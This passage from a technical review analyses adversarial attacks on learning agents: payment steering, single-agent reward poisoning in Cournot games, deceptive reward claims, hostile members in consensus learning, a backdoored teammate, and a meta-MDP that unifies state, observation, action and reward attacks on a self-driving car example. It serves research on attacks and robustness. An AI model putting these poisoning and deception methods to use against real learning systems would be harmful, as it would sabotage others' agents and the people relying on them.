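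Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend this to games with several moves and hidden information, where the outsider sees only how each round unfolded. They return to the obvious method but give each payment they test a new context, which is a label that the agents see. They assume that agents keep a separate learning record for each context, so past payments no longer interfere. During play, their algorithm learns the rewards, computes the best equilibrium for the outsider and steers the agents towards it. The average departure from the outsider's recommendations falls like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could do this.

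Such methods would let an attacker do without access to the agents' rewards, but they could take many rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar's bound on the number of rounds sufficient for a single comparison includes a factor of about $5{,}256/\varepsilon^2$, which is over 500,000 for an accuracy of 0.1. Their agents also have to start learning afresh in every new context and resume where they left off when an old one returns, which an attacker's victims may have no reason to do.

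All these guarantees depend on the agents having low regret. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) does not assume low regret and considers agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the altered rewards. If the agents do not disclose how they update, the mediator must choose payments without knowing how they will respond, and it cannot restart the agents to practise on them.

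## How much can an attacker do through a single agent?

The online attacks in the previous section need access to every agent that strays from the target, but an attacker may be able to reach only one. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) showed that in a large class of games, poisoning one agent is enough to keep the whole group from reaching its equilibrium, and the total amount of poisoning needed is sublinear. However, the attacker has much less control over where the group ends up, and when there are many agents, the attack mostly harms the poisoned agent.

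### Games with one resting point

The agents in this work choose numbers instead of picking from a short list of actions. The main example is Cournot competition, in which $n$ firms each decide how much of the same product to make. Firm $i$ makes $x_i$ units and earns

$$u_i(x) = x_i\Big(a - b\sum_j x_j\Big) - c\,x_i,$$

where the bracket is the market price, which falls as total output rises, and $c$ is the cost of making one unit. Yao and colleagues set $a = 10$, $b = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, and let each firm make between 0 and 50 units. If the other firms make $S$ units in total, a firm's best reply is $90 - S/2$. With ten firms, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to make $180/11 = 16.36$ units and earn 13.39.

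This game is strongly monotone. Let $v_i(x)$ be the rate at which agent $i$'s payoff changes as it raises its own action. A game is $\beta$-strongly monotone if, for any two joint actions $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\big(v_i(x') - v_i(x)\big) \;\le\; -\beta\,\|x' - x\|^2.$$

In practice this means that if two copies of the game start from different joint actions, and every agent keeps moving in the direction that raises its own payoff, the two copies drift together. There is therefore only one equilibrium, and learners can find it without knowing the game. In the Cournot game $\beta = b$. (Yao and colleagues give $2b$, which fails when some firms raise their output by as much as others cut theirs.)

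The agents see only their own payoffs after each round. A learning method has rate $\alpha$ if the expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls like $t^{-2\alpha}$. The MD-SCB method reaches $\alpha = 1/4$, the best possible rate with such limited feedback.

### A payoff function moved sideways

The attacker picks a victim $k$ and a shift $\delta$, and shows the victim payoffs from a false function:

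$$\tilde u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta,\, x_{-k}) + \Delta(x_{-k}).$$

Shifting the function by $\delta$ moves the victim's best reply by the same amount. If the true best reply to the others is $B$, the false one is $B - \delta$. The extra term $\Delta$ doesn't depend on the victim's own action, so it has no effect on the victim's choice. The attacker uses it to save on corruption, by setting

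$$\Delta = u_k(B - \delta,\, x_{-k}) - u_k(B,\, x_{-k}).$$

The false payoff then equals the true one at the false best reply, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Similarly, Liu and Lai's reward attack has nothing to change once the agents follow the target.

Suppose the attacker shifts one firm's payoffs by 5. That firm now aims for 5 units less than its true best reply. When it cuts output, the price rises and the other nine firms expand, which lowers the victim's best reply further. The process settles at a new equilibrium:

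| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim's output** | 16.36 | 7.27 |
| **Each other firm's output** | 16.36 | 17.27 |
| **Victim's profit** | 13.39 | 6.28 |
| **Each other firm's profit** | 13.39 | 14.92 |

In this game the corruption is exactly $2b\delta$ times the difference between the false best reply and the victim's actual output, or 0.5 for each unit of difference. When the attack begins at the old equilibrium, the false best reply is 11.36, so the attacker reports a profit of 10.89 instead of 13.39. The corruption shrinks to zero as the victim's output approaches its false best reply, so the victim ends up seeing its true profit of 6.28. It could earn 7.53 by making 12.27 units, but the attacker would then report a profit of 5.03.

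Yao and colleagues' main theorem covers any strongly monotone game and any learning method that converges in such games. It has two parts. The new equilibrium $\tilde x^*$ lies at least a fixed distance from the old one,

$$\|\tilde x^* - x^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\beta\,|\delta|}{\max \rho(H)},$$

where $\rho(H)$ measures the size of the matrix of second derivatives of the payoffs. The expected total corruption is at most of the order of $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$ when the rate $\alpha$ refers to squared distance, as it does here. The shift must also be small enough that the false game remains strongly monotone, or the agents might not converge at all. In the Cournot game the payoffs have constant curvature and any shift qualifies. In a Tullock contest, where each contestant's chance of winning a prize depends on its share of the total effort, the shifts covered by the theorem get smaller as contestants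 join.

The distance guarantee is very loose. In the example above, it gives a displacement of at least 0.45, while the actual displacement is 9.49. The cost guarantee omits a constant, and its sublinear growth only becomes noticeable over many rounds. For the fastest learners, it grows like $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million rounds.

To run the attack, the attacker must know the victim's payoff function and see every agent's action in each round. It doesn't need to know the other agents' payoffs or any agent's algorithm. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn the victim's payoffs by watching it, but leave this to future work. To predict where the agents will end up, the attacker must also know how the others respond to the victim. In a game like this one, the attacker can choose only how far the victim moves and in which direction, and every other firm always moves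 a tenth as far the opposite way. An attacker who can shift all the firms' payoffs can move the equilibrium in any direction.

### What happens in larger groups

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on MD-SCB in this Cournot game with 10, 50 and 100 firms, using a shift of 10. They tried three learning-rate schedules, proportional to $t^{-0.5}$, $t^{-0.7}$ and $t^{-0.9}$ ($\alpha = 0.25$, 0.15 and 0.05), and averaged each result over 20 simulations. Under attack, play stopped approaching the original equilibrium at every group size. The faster the learners converged, the less corruption the attacker used. But with ten firms and the slowest schedule, total corruption reached hundreds of thousands in fewer than 20,000 rounds, so the average per round was comparable to a firm's whole profit at equilibrium.

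They also found that the displacement shrank as the number of firms grew, which they took to confirm the theorem. But the theorem gives only a lower limit, and the exact solution of the Cournot game tells a different story. If no firm hits a limit on its output, the attack changes the outputs by

$$\frac{2\delta n}{n+1} \;\text{ for the victim}, \qquad \frac{2\delta}{n+1} \;\text{ for each other firm.}$$

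The victim's change does not shrink as $n$ grows. In the main experiments, however, a shift of 10 would take the victim's output below zero, so the victim can only stop producing. It can cut its output by at most 16.4 units when there are ten firms and 1.8 when there are a hundred, which would explain the trend. The corruption also can't fade to zero in this case, because the victim never reaches its false best reply. It levels off at 1 per round with ten firms and at about 9 with a hundred.

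In an appendix, Yao and colleagues repeat the experiments with a shift of $-10$, which makes the victim produce too much and avoids the problem. The exact displacement is then about 19 with ten firms and 20 with a hundred. They report a decline here too, perhaps because play had not settled by the end of the runs. They found no clear trend for MAMD, a different learning method.

The effect on each of the other firms does shrink as the group grows. A shift of $-10$ lowers their output by 1.8 units each in a group of ten and by 0.2 in a group of a hundred. "Ruin" in the paper's title is therefore a strong word for the effect on a large market, although it may suit the effect on the victim. The group as a whole can even gain. In the ten-firm example, a shift of 5 raises total profit from 134 to 141 because the victim cuts its output, which supports the price. A shift of $-10$ lowers total profit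 to 120. Yao and colleagues point out that a well-meaning planner could improve an outcome by using the same method to influence one agent.

### Speed against robustness

Faster learners are cheaper to attack, as they were in Ma, Wu and Zhu's repeated games. This suggests a defence: make the learning rate fall faster, so that each false payoff has less influence, and accept slower convergence. Yao and colleagues worked out how much this buys for MD-SCB. Suppose the total corruption up to any round $t$ is at most of the order of $t^\rho$, spread over any number of agents, and the learning rate is proportional to $t^{-\phi}$. The expected squared distance from the true equilibrium is then at most of the order of

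$$\max\Big\{\,T^{\phi - 1},\;\; T^{-\phi},\;\; T^{\rho - (\phi+1)/2}\Big\}.$$

The last term is the accumulated effect of the corruption, and it vanishes over time if $\rho < (\phi+1)/2$. Raising $\phi$ towards 1 can satisfy this condition for any sublinear amount of corruption, but it also makes the first term fall more slowly. A designer who knows $\rho$ can balance the two terms by setting $\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}(\rho + \tfrac12)$.

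Convergence is then much slower. With $\rho = 0.8$, the best choice is $\phi = 0.87$, and the squared distance falls like $T^{-0.13}$ instead of $T^{-0.5}$. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 million times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for the fastest schedule without an attack. The designer must also estimate the attacker's budget in advance.

Putting the attack and the defence together gives limits on how much corruption it takes to displace the equilibrium. Write the smallest sufficient budget as $T^{\rho^*}$, for learners with rate $\alpha$. Yao and colleagues show that

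$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \rho^* \;\le\; 1 - \frac{2\alpha}{3}.$$

The lower limit comes from MD-SCB's resistance to every attack of this kind, and the upper limit comes from the cost of the shifting attack. For the fastest learners, the limits are 0.75 and 0.83, or about 32,000 and 100,000 over a million rounds, leaving out constants. Yao and colleagues list three questions that this gap leaves open: which attack has the lowest cost, which learning method is most robust, and whether an attacker gains by seeing the method before choosing the attack.

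In the Cournot game, at least, the gap comes from the published proof, and a shorter argument closes it. The corruption is proportional to the difference between the victim's output and its false best reply, so it is at most a constant times the distance of play from the new equilibrium. If the expected squared distance falls like $t^{-2\alpha}$, the expected distance falls at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$, since an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. The total corruption over $T$ rounds is therefore at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$, which matches the lower limit. The published proof loses a third of the exponent because it treats rounds with unusually large errors separately. The shorter argument works only if the victim can reach the new equilibrium.

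An attacker who only wants to delay the agents needs less corruption. MD-SCB on its fastest schedule is guaranteed to keep its full speed only if the corruption stays below about $T^{0.25}$. Between that level and $T^{0.75}$, it still reaches the true equilibrium, but the guarantee on its speed gets worse.

This trade-off between speed and robustness may not apply to every learning method. For MAMD, Yao and colleagues prove a bound that improves on both as the method's parameter rises to its largest permitted value, where MAMD withstands corruption up to $T^{2/3}$. In simulations, however, faster versions of MAMD still took less corruption to attack.

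Work on other settings also finds that corruption mainly hurts the corrupted player. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) studies players who depart from their prescribed algorithm, and bounds everyone's regret by the size of the departures. For two-player games, *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) shows that a player's regret bound must grow in proportion to its own corruption, but need only grow with the square root of its opponent's. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that play still converges to a Nash equilibrium if the total corruption is finite.

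### Attackers who take part in the game

A participant usually can't change what the victim observes, but the victim still responds to how the participant behaves.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the attacker controls the victim's peer throughout training. The victim learns a policy that is best, or within $\epsilon$ of best, against the peer's policy. The attacker wants one particular policy to be the only one that meets this condition, and measures the effort of the attack by how far the peer departs from its usual behaviour.

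A one-step example shows the limits of this method. The peer picks $a$ or $b$, and normally picks $a$. The victim can pick $a$, $b$ or do nothing. It gets 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and $r$, between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer picks $a$ with probability $q$, the victim earns $q$ on average from $a$ and $1-q$ from $b$, and one of these is always at least 0.5. The attack can therefore work only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$, and only if the peer randomises. With $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the smallest change to the peer's behaviour that works is to pick $a$ 60% of the time. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$, whatever its starting value.

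In longer games, the peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and which states the victim visits. These two effects multiply, so it is hard even to tell whether an attack exists. The problem becomes easy if the peer has no influence on the transitions and the victim's target policy keeps visiting every state. The paper's main algorithm calculates how often the victim visits each state under the peer's current policy, treats those frequencies as fixed to get the easy problem, and solves it while allowing only a small change to the peer's policy. It then recalculates the frequencies and repeats.

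The algorithm needs a model of the environment. It found attacks with a lower cost than simpler methods did in a nine-state navigation task and in a warehouse task where the victim buys stock and the attacker controls demand. The cost rose, or the attack became impossible, when the victim was less reliable at finding its best reply or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time. A neural-network version needs no model, and trains the peer and a simulated victim in turn, with more training for the victim. In two tasks where the peer can obstruct the victim, this version was more successful than hand-written strategies at teaching newly trained victims to stop short of their goal. In the navigation task it did no better than the alternatives.

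The peer has to behave oddly for as long as the victim is learning. Lying can be cheaper. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, consider a two-player Markov game in which the victim knows its own rewards but has to rely on outside information about the attacker's. The attacker knows both reward functions and can plant a false version of its own. In their example, the victim picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and the victim's payoff comes first:

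| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows these payoffs, it expects the attacker to play L, so it plays D and gets 1, and the attacker gets nothing. (The victim also plays D in the game's other equilibria, where the attacker randomises, though McMahan and colleagues call this equilibrium unique.) If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker prefers R, the victim plays U, the attacker plays L, and the attacker gets 5.

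A victim that distrusts everything it hears can protect itself only partly. Its safest strategy is to choose U or D with equal probability, which guarantees it an average of 0.5, compared with 0 when it is deceived and 1 when it knows the truth. The attacker still plays L and averages 2.5.

McMahan and colleagues limit the search for a good lie to false rewards that would give the attacker a dominant strategy. Under the usual assumption that players are rational, a victim who believes these rewards will expect the attacker to play that strategy, so the attacker only has to choose which actions to pretend to prefer. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it tries every action the attacker could pretend to prefer, works out the victim's best replies, and keeps the action that gives the attacker the highest guaranteed payoff. It runs in time polynomial in the size of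 the game.

McMahan and colleagues state that this algorithm finds the best lie of its kind. That is true of one-shot games, but it can fail in games with several steps, because a lie about a later state also affects whether the victim goes there. Suppose the victim first chooses between state A and state B, and B gives the victim 0.5 and the attacker nothing. In A, one lie would earn the attacker 6 but lead the victim to expect 0, and another would earn the attacker 5 and lead the victim to expect 1. The algorithm picks the lie worth 6, so the victim chooses B and the attacker gets nothing. With the other lie, the victim would have chosen A and the attacker would have got 5. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't test how readily a learning agent would accept false information of this kind, or keep believing it after seeing the attacker play.

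A dishonest agent can influence its teammates more directly when they learn from one another's estimates. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a design in which every agent sees the state and the joint action but only its own reward, and all are meant to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent keeps a running estimate of that average and of the value of each state. After every step, it updates these estimates with its own reward, sends them to its neighbours, and replaces them with a weighted average of what it and its neighbours sent. The attacker is a team member that follows the same procedure but skips the averaging, so the estimates it sends are based only on its own reward.

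This is enough to take over the team. Suppose five agents give equal weight to all five estimates, and four of them start at 0 while the attacker stays at 10. Averaging moves the four to 2 after one round, then to 3.6, then to 4.9. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The four agents' own rewards pull their estimates back, but the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the averaging weights don't, so the attacker prevails in the long run. Figura and colleagues proved that all the agents' estimates converge to those that fit the attacker's reward, and that the agents' policies then settle where they locally maximise the attacker's objective, up to the error in the estimates. The attacker can also invent the reward it uses, so it can choose the objective the team pursues.

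The proof assumes exactly one attacker, linear estimates and a network that connects all the agents on average over time. In a test, Figura and colleagues replaced the linear estimates with neural networks. Five agents moved around a six-by-six grid, and each had its own cell to reach and lost reward for being far from it and for collisions. After 200 episodes of training without an attacker, all five reached their cells, but when one of them was an attacker, only the attacker did. The honest agents lose the most here because they adopt one another's estimates, whereas in the Cournot game one corrupted firm in a large market barely affects the other firms. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) studies how to keep such a team learning when some of its members are hostile.

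One agent can do wide damage even when the agents share no estimates, because they can still depend closely on each other. In *BLAST* (2025), a single agent with a hidden backdoor drew its teammates out of position in a pursuit game, and the team took longer to catch its targets.

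## How does a meta-MDP put four kinds of attack into one model?

Each attack so far needed its own analysis. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a single model for attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, alone or in any combination. They treat the attacker as an agent with its own MDP, called the meta-MDP. The attacker's actions in this MDP are its manipulations.

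The victim in this model has finished learning and follows a fixed policy that depends only on its current observation (victims that remember or learn come later). Every attack in the model is therefore a test-time attack, even one that falsifies rewards.

### Four moments in a time step

In the MDPs described so far, the agent sees the state itself. Here it may see only an observation, such as a camera image, which the environment generates with probability $O(o \mid s)$. The victim's policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action after observation $o$. Rewards can also be random, with probabilities $R(r \mid s,a)$.

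Suppose a self-driving car decides every morning whether to take a certain road. The road is safe with probability 0.8 and icy with probability 0.2. The car goes if it sees a safe road and stops if it sees ice. The reward for going is 1 on a safe road and $-5$ on ice, and the reward for stopping is 0. The car's camera is accurate, so without an attack the car never drives on ice and its average reward is 0.8.

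McMahan and colleagues divide each time step at the four points where the victim and the environment exchange information. At each point the attacker sees the new piece of information before it takes effect, and may replace it:

| Moment | What the attacker sees | What it could do on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **1. State** | The state the environment is about to enter | Spray water on a safe road so that it freezes |
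| **2. Observation** | The observation on its way to the victim | Feed the car a picture of a dry road |
| **3. Action** | The action the victim has chosen | Send "go" to the engine when the car chose to stop |
| **4. Reward** | The reward on its way to the victim | Report a lower score for the trip |

A state attack changes the environment itself. If the attacker ices the road, an accurate camera shows the ice, and both the reward and the next state depend on it. An observation attack doesn't change the road and affects only the car's choice. Many papers also call this a "state attack" because in their settings the observation is supposed to be the state. McMahan and colleagues call it a perceived-state attack in that case.

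### What the attacker may change

An attacker that changed anything into anything would be easy to catch, and some changes are physically impossible. The model therefore includes feasible sets, which list the replacements open to the attacker at each moment:

$$\mathcal{B}(s) \subseteq S, \qquad \mathcal{B}(s,o) \subseteq \mathcal{O}, \qquad \mathcal{B}(s,o,a) \subseteq A, \qquad \mathcal{B}(s,o,a,r) \subseteq \mathcal{R}.$$

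Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards. If a set contains only the true value, the attacker cannot manipulate that signal. An analyst can therefore study any one attack surface, or any combination, by reducing the other sets to their true values.

The sets depend on what has already happened in the time step because some changes look suspicious only in context. Suppose the car's owner can see the camera picture and would notice if the car set off towards ice. The attacker can turn "stop" into "go" only when the picture shows a safe road, so $\mathcal{B}(\text{icy}, \text{ice}, \text{stop})$ contains only "stop", while $\mathcal{B}(\text{icy}, \text{safe}, \text{stop})$ also contains "go".

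### The definition

A state of the meta-MDP, or meta-state, is the record of the current time step so far. It begins as a state alone and grows by one entry at each moment, so the set of meta-states is

$$\overline{S} = S \;\cup\; (S \times \mathcal{O}) \;\cup\; (S \times \mathcal{O} \times A) \;\cup\; (S \times \mathcal{O} \times A \times \mathcal{R}).$$

A meta-action is a replacement from the matching feasible set. With a dagger marking the attacker's choice, there are four transition rules:

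| Record so far | Attacker chooses | Next record | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $s^\dagger$ | $(s^\dagger, o)$ | $O(o \mid s^\dagger)$ |
| $(s,o)$ | $o^\dagger$ | $(s, o^\dagger, a)$ | $\pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$ |
| $(s,o,a)$ | $a^\dagger$ | $(s, o, a^\dagger, r)$ | $R(r \mid s, a^\dagger)$ |
| $(s,o,a,r)$ | $r^\dagger$ | $s'$ | $P(s' \mid s,a)$ |

The letters without daggers stand for the values in the record at that point, including any the attacker changed earlier. For example, suppose the road is icy and the attacker can change only observations. The record starts as (icy). The attacker does not change the road, and the camera produces a picture of ice, so the record becomes (icy, ice). The attacker replaces that picture with one of a safe road and the car decides to go, which gives (icy, safe, go). The car drives onto the ice, and the record ends as (icy, safe, go, $-5$).

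The attacker has its own reward function $g$. It receives $g(s,a,r^\dagger)$ after the fourth move and nothing after the other three. A purely hostile attacker has $g = -r^\dagger$, so it gains whatever the victim loses.

One time step of the environment takes four moves in the meta-MDP, so McMahan and colleagues replace the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{1/4}$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, each move multiplies later rewards by about 0.974, and four moves multiply them by 0.9. The attacker's first reward comes on the fourth move, after three discounts, so its total discounted reward in the meta-MDP is $\gamma^{3/4}$ (here about 0.92) times its actual total. The published proposition treats the two totals as equal. The error is harmless because multiplying every total by the same number doesn't change which attack is best.

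### Why the record is enough

In an MDP, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The record meets this requirement because, in each of the four rules, the probability depends only on the record and the attacker's choice. The latest signal alone would not be enough. If the attacker knew only that the car had decided to stop, it couldn't tell whether sending "go" to the engine would give the car a reward of 1 or −5. That depends on whether the road is icy, which the record includes.

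The attacker can discard the record at the end of the time step. The next state depends only on the current state and the action that reached the environment, and a victim without memory doesn't respond to anything earlier.

The original values can be dropped from the record even sooner. Once the attacker has made a safe road icy, it no longer matters that the road was safe. The false observation also has no further effect once the car has chosen its action, and it stays in the record only because the later feasible sets may depend on it.

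The step-by-step protocol that McMahan and colleagues give for running an attack differs from the definition because it bases the attacker's later choices on the original values. An attacker that followed the protocol literally would ice a safe road, still treat it as safe, and let the car see the ice and stop. Under the definition, the attacker knows the road is icy and hides the ice.

As in any finite discounted MDP, the attacker doesn't need to randomise or remember anything from before the current time step.

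Some limits on the attacker require a longer record. Suppose it can make at most one change per time step. The record (icy, ice) doesn't show whether the road froze naturally or the attacker froze it, so the feasible set for observations cannot depend on whether the attacker has already made its change. The record would need a counter. A budget for the whole attack would also need a counter, which would carry over between time steps.

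The definition leaves out attack cost, which matters so much in the earlier attacks. But an analyst can easily subtract a cost for each change when the attacker makes it, because each meta-state contains the value that the attacker is about to replace.

### The best attacks on the road

The table shows what a purely hostile attacker earns on an average morning. The feasible sets let it give any value to the signals it can change, except that it can lower a reward by at most 1.

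| What the attacker can change | Best attack | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | None | $-0.8$ |
| **State** | Ice every safe road | 0 |
| **Observation** | Show ice on safe roads and a safe road on icy ones | 1 |
| **Action** | Stop the car on safe roads and send it onto icy ones | 1 |
| **State and observation** | Ice every safe road and always show a safe one | 5 |
| **Reward** | Lower every reward by 1 | 0.2 |

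The attacker finds these values by working backwards through the time step. If it can change observations, it can make the car go or stop. A safe road is then worth 0 to the attacker, because its best option is to make the car stop, and an icy road is worth 5. The road is icy on a fifth of mornings, so the average value is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1$.

If the attacker can also change the state, it turns every safe road icy, then hides the ice, and gets 5 each time. A state attack alone only keeps the car at home, so the attacker avoids losing 0.8 but never causes an accident. State and action attacks together also yield 5, because the attacker can ice the road and then override the car's decision to stop.

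The timing of a state attack matters too. McMahan and colleagues note that an attacker might instead change the state after the victim has chosen its action. Their results apply to both versions, as they say, but the attacker's gain can be very different. If the road freezes after the car has decided to go, the car cannot react. The attacker then gets 5 on the 80% of mornings when the road starts out safe and 0 on the others, an average of 4 instead of 0.

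Restricting the feasible sets lowers these figures. An observation attacker that can hide ice but not fake it gets $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 5 = 0.2$, and one that can fake ice but not hide it gets 0.

Even small changes can become detectable over time. Russo and Proutiere (2021) argue in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* that limiting the size of each change does not guarantee that an attack goes unnoticed. Under the best observation attack in the table, the car sees ice on 80% of mornings instead of 20%, which would look odd to anyone who knew the local weather.

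Observation and action attacks do equally well in this example because one picture makes the car go and another makes it stop. If the car always went, whatever it saw, the attacker would get 0.2 with or without false pictures, because such a car already loses 0.2 on average. The attacker would still get 1 by overriding the car's actions. An attacker that can substitute any action never does worse than one that can only change observations, because it can pick the most damaging action directly.

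In an appendix, McMahan and colleagues offer a simpler meta-MDP for cases like this one, where the victim sees the state and its policy and the rewards are deterministic. Its states are the environment's states, and in each time step the attacker picks one manipulation of one kind. This version is easier to solve but not equivalent to the full one, because it rules out combined attacks. On the road, an attacker with access to both states and observations would get only 1 in this version, instead of 5 in the full one.

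### False rewards and target policies

The reward attack differs from the others in the table because it doesn't change what the car does. The reward arrives after the car has acted, and a fixed policy doesn't respond to it. The car still drives on 80% of mornings and still earns a true average of 0.8. Only the reported average falls, to $-0.2$, and the attacker gains 0.2 because $g$ counts the reported reward. (Some of the false rewards, such as $-1$ for stopping, don't otherwise occur in the example, so the set $\mathcal{R}$ has to include them.)

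A reward attack in this model also requires no planning. The false reward affects neither the next state nor any later action, so the attacker picks the feasible reward that makes $g$ largest at that moment. If $g$ doesn't depend on the reward, a reward attack is useless.

An attacker may also want the victim to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. For this goal McMahan and colleagues use

$$g(s,a,r) = \mathbb{1}[a = \pi^\dagger(s)],$$

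which pays the attacker 1 whenever the action matches the target. They describe this as wanting the victim to choose the target action. But the action in the record at the fourth moment is the one that reached the environment, after any override. Suppose the target is for the car always to stop. An attacker that can override actions sends "stop" to the engine every morning and gets the full reward of 1, even though the car chose to go on 80% of those mornings.

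Liu and Lai's loss, by contrast, counts the actions that the agents chose themselves, and every override counts against their attacker. To use that standard here, an analyst can reward the attacker at the third moment instead, when the record still contains the victim's own choice. An override alone then earns no reward, and the attacker has to make the car choose to stop, for instance by showing it ice.

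The model needs little change to cover several victims. The action $a$ becomes a joint action and the policy $\pi$ a joint policy, so the attacker can treat the group as one victim with many actions. Because the victims' policies are fixed, they don't adjust to one another, and the competing equilibria that made earlier attacks harder don't arise.

### Earlier models of a single surface

Researchers had already used MDPs to find the best attack on one surface. They concentrated on observations, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists among the most extensively studied targets. The standard model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, who give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The attacker shows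 the victim a false state from a set $\mathcal{B}(s)$, usually of states close to the true one, while the environment continues from the true state. Against a fixed policy, the lowest value that the attacker can force on the victim satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, because it affects only the victim's choice of action. The reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$.

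Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, wrote this problem out as an ordinary MDP for the attacker. The attacker's action is the state it shows, its reward is minus the victim's, and the transition probabilities are

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

A large penalty for showing any other state keeps the attacker within the feasible set. The meta-MDP produces the same attacks if the victim normally sees the true state and the attacker can change only observations. This formula multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's transition probabilities because it covers a whole time step in one move, while the meta-MDP handles them in separate moves.

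Zhang and colleagues also used this model to show that a victim can be vulnerable even without neural network errors. Their victim navigates a grid using exact tables of values and reaches the goal when there is no interference. An attacker that can shift the victim's perceived position by one cell makes it run into a trap repeatedly.

The attacker's problem becomes very large when observations are images, because every possible false image is a separate action for the attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem by using the fact that a false image matters only through the action it makes the victim take. Against a deterministic victim, one part of the attack chooses which action to provoke, and another searches for a small change to the image that provokes it. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the first part has far fewer options to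 choose from. Against a victim that randomises, the first part chooses how to shift the probabilities of the victim's actions.

In Pong, Sun and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack lowered one victim's average score from 21, the best possible, to $-21$, the worst. The direct method of Zhang and colleagues, with the same number of training steps, left the score at 20. The direct method did far better on simulated robots, where observations are much smaller, and it beat Sun and colleagues' newer attack on one of the four robots. Unlike that attack, it doesn't need to know the victim's policy.

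Sun and colleagues stress that an attacker has to plan ahead. Many earlier attacks were myopic, meaning they spoiled only the victim's current choice. Suppose the road example lasts two mornings. If the car goes the first morning, it reaches a mountain pass that is always icy, and if it stops, it stays where it is. The first morning's road is safe, and the attacker can change only observations. A myopic attacker makes the car stop, and so gains 0 that morning and 1 on average the next. A patient attacker lets the car go, losing 1 that morning and gaining 5 at the pass. With a discount factor of 0.9, the patient attacker's total is 3.5 and the myopic one's is 0.9.

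Later papers keep the same basic model. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker sees the true state and shows the victim a perturbed one. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind had to keep the perturbed state within a fixed distance of the true one. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats a fully trained victim as part of the environment and solves an ordinary MDP for the attacker.

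Research on action attacks developed separately, and it began as much with robustness to accidents as with robustness to adversaries. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two kinds of interference with a robot. In the first, an adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the robot's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, like a sudden push. In the second, the robot carries out the mixture $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha \bar a$, as if a constant force were acting on it. The paper models both as zero-sum games to train robust policies, so the victim adapts to the adversary instead of staying fixed.

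If the victim's policy is held fixed, mixing becomes a feasible set in the meta-MDP, where the attacker can replace each action $a$ with any action of the form $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. The meta-MDP attacker has the advantage of seeing the victim's action before choosing its own, but this matters only if the victim randomises. The sudden push fits less neatly because an override in the meta-MDP always succeeds. An analyst would have to change the third transition rule so that the override works only with probability $\alpha$. On the road, an attacker whose overrides work 10% of the time gets an average of $0.9 \times (-0.8) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.62$, so the car still earns 0.62 on average.

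Russo and Proutiere's model comes closest to the third moment of the meta-MDP. Each state in their attacker's MDP is a pair $(s,a)$ of the environment's state and the action the victim has just chosen, and the attacker decides which action to send on. But they calculate the reward from the action the victim chose, even when the attacker replaces it. A car that chose to stop would score 0 even if the attacker had sent it onto the ice. In the one-morning example, an attacker judged this way would gain nothing by overriding actions. It could do damage only over several time steps, by steering the car into worse states.

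*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several attack surfaces at once without a meta-MDP. Its attacker can alter any component of the environment's MDP, including the rules that generate observations and next states. The attacker in the meta-MDP instead replaces individual states, observations, actions and rewards as they occur, without changing those rules.

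## What can be computed from the meta-MDP, and at what cost?

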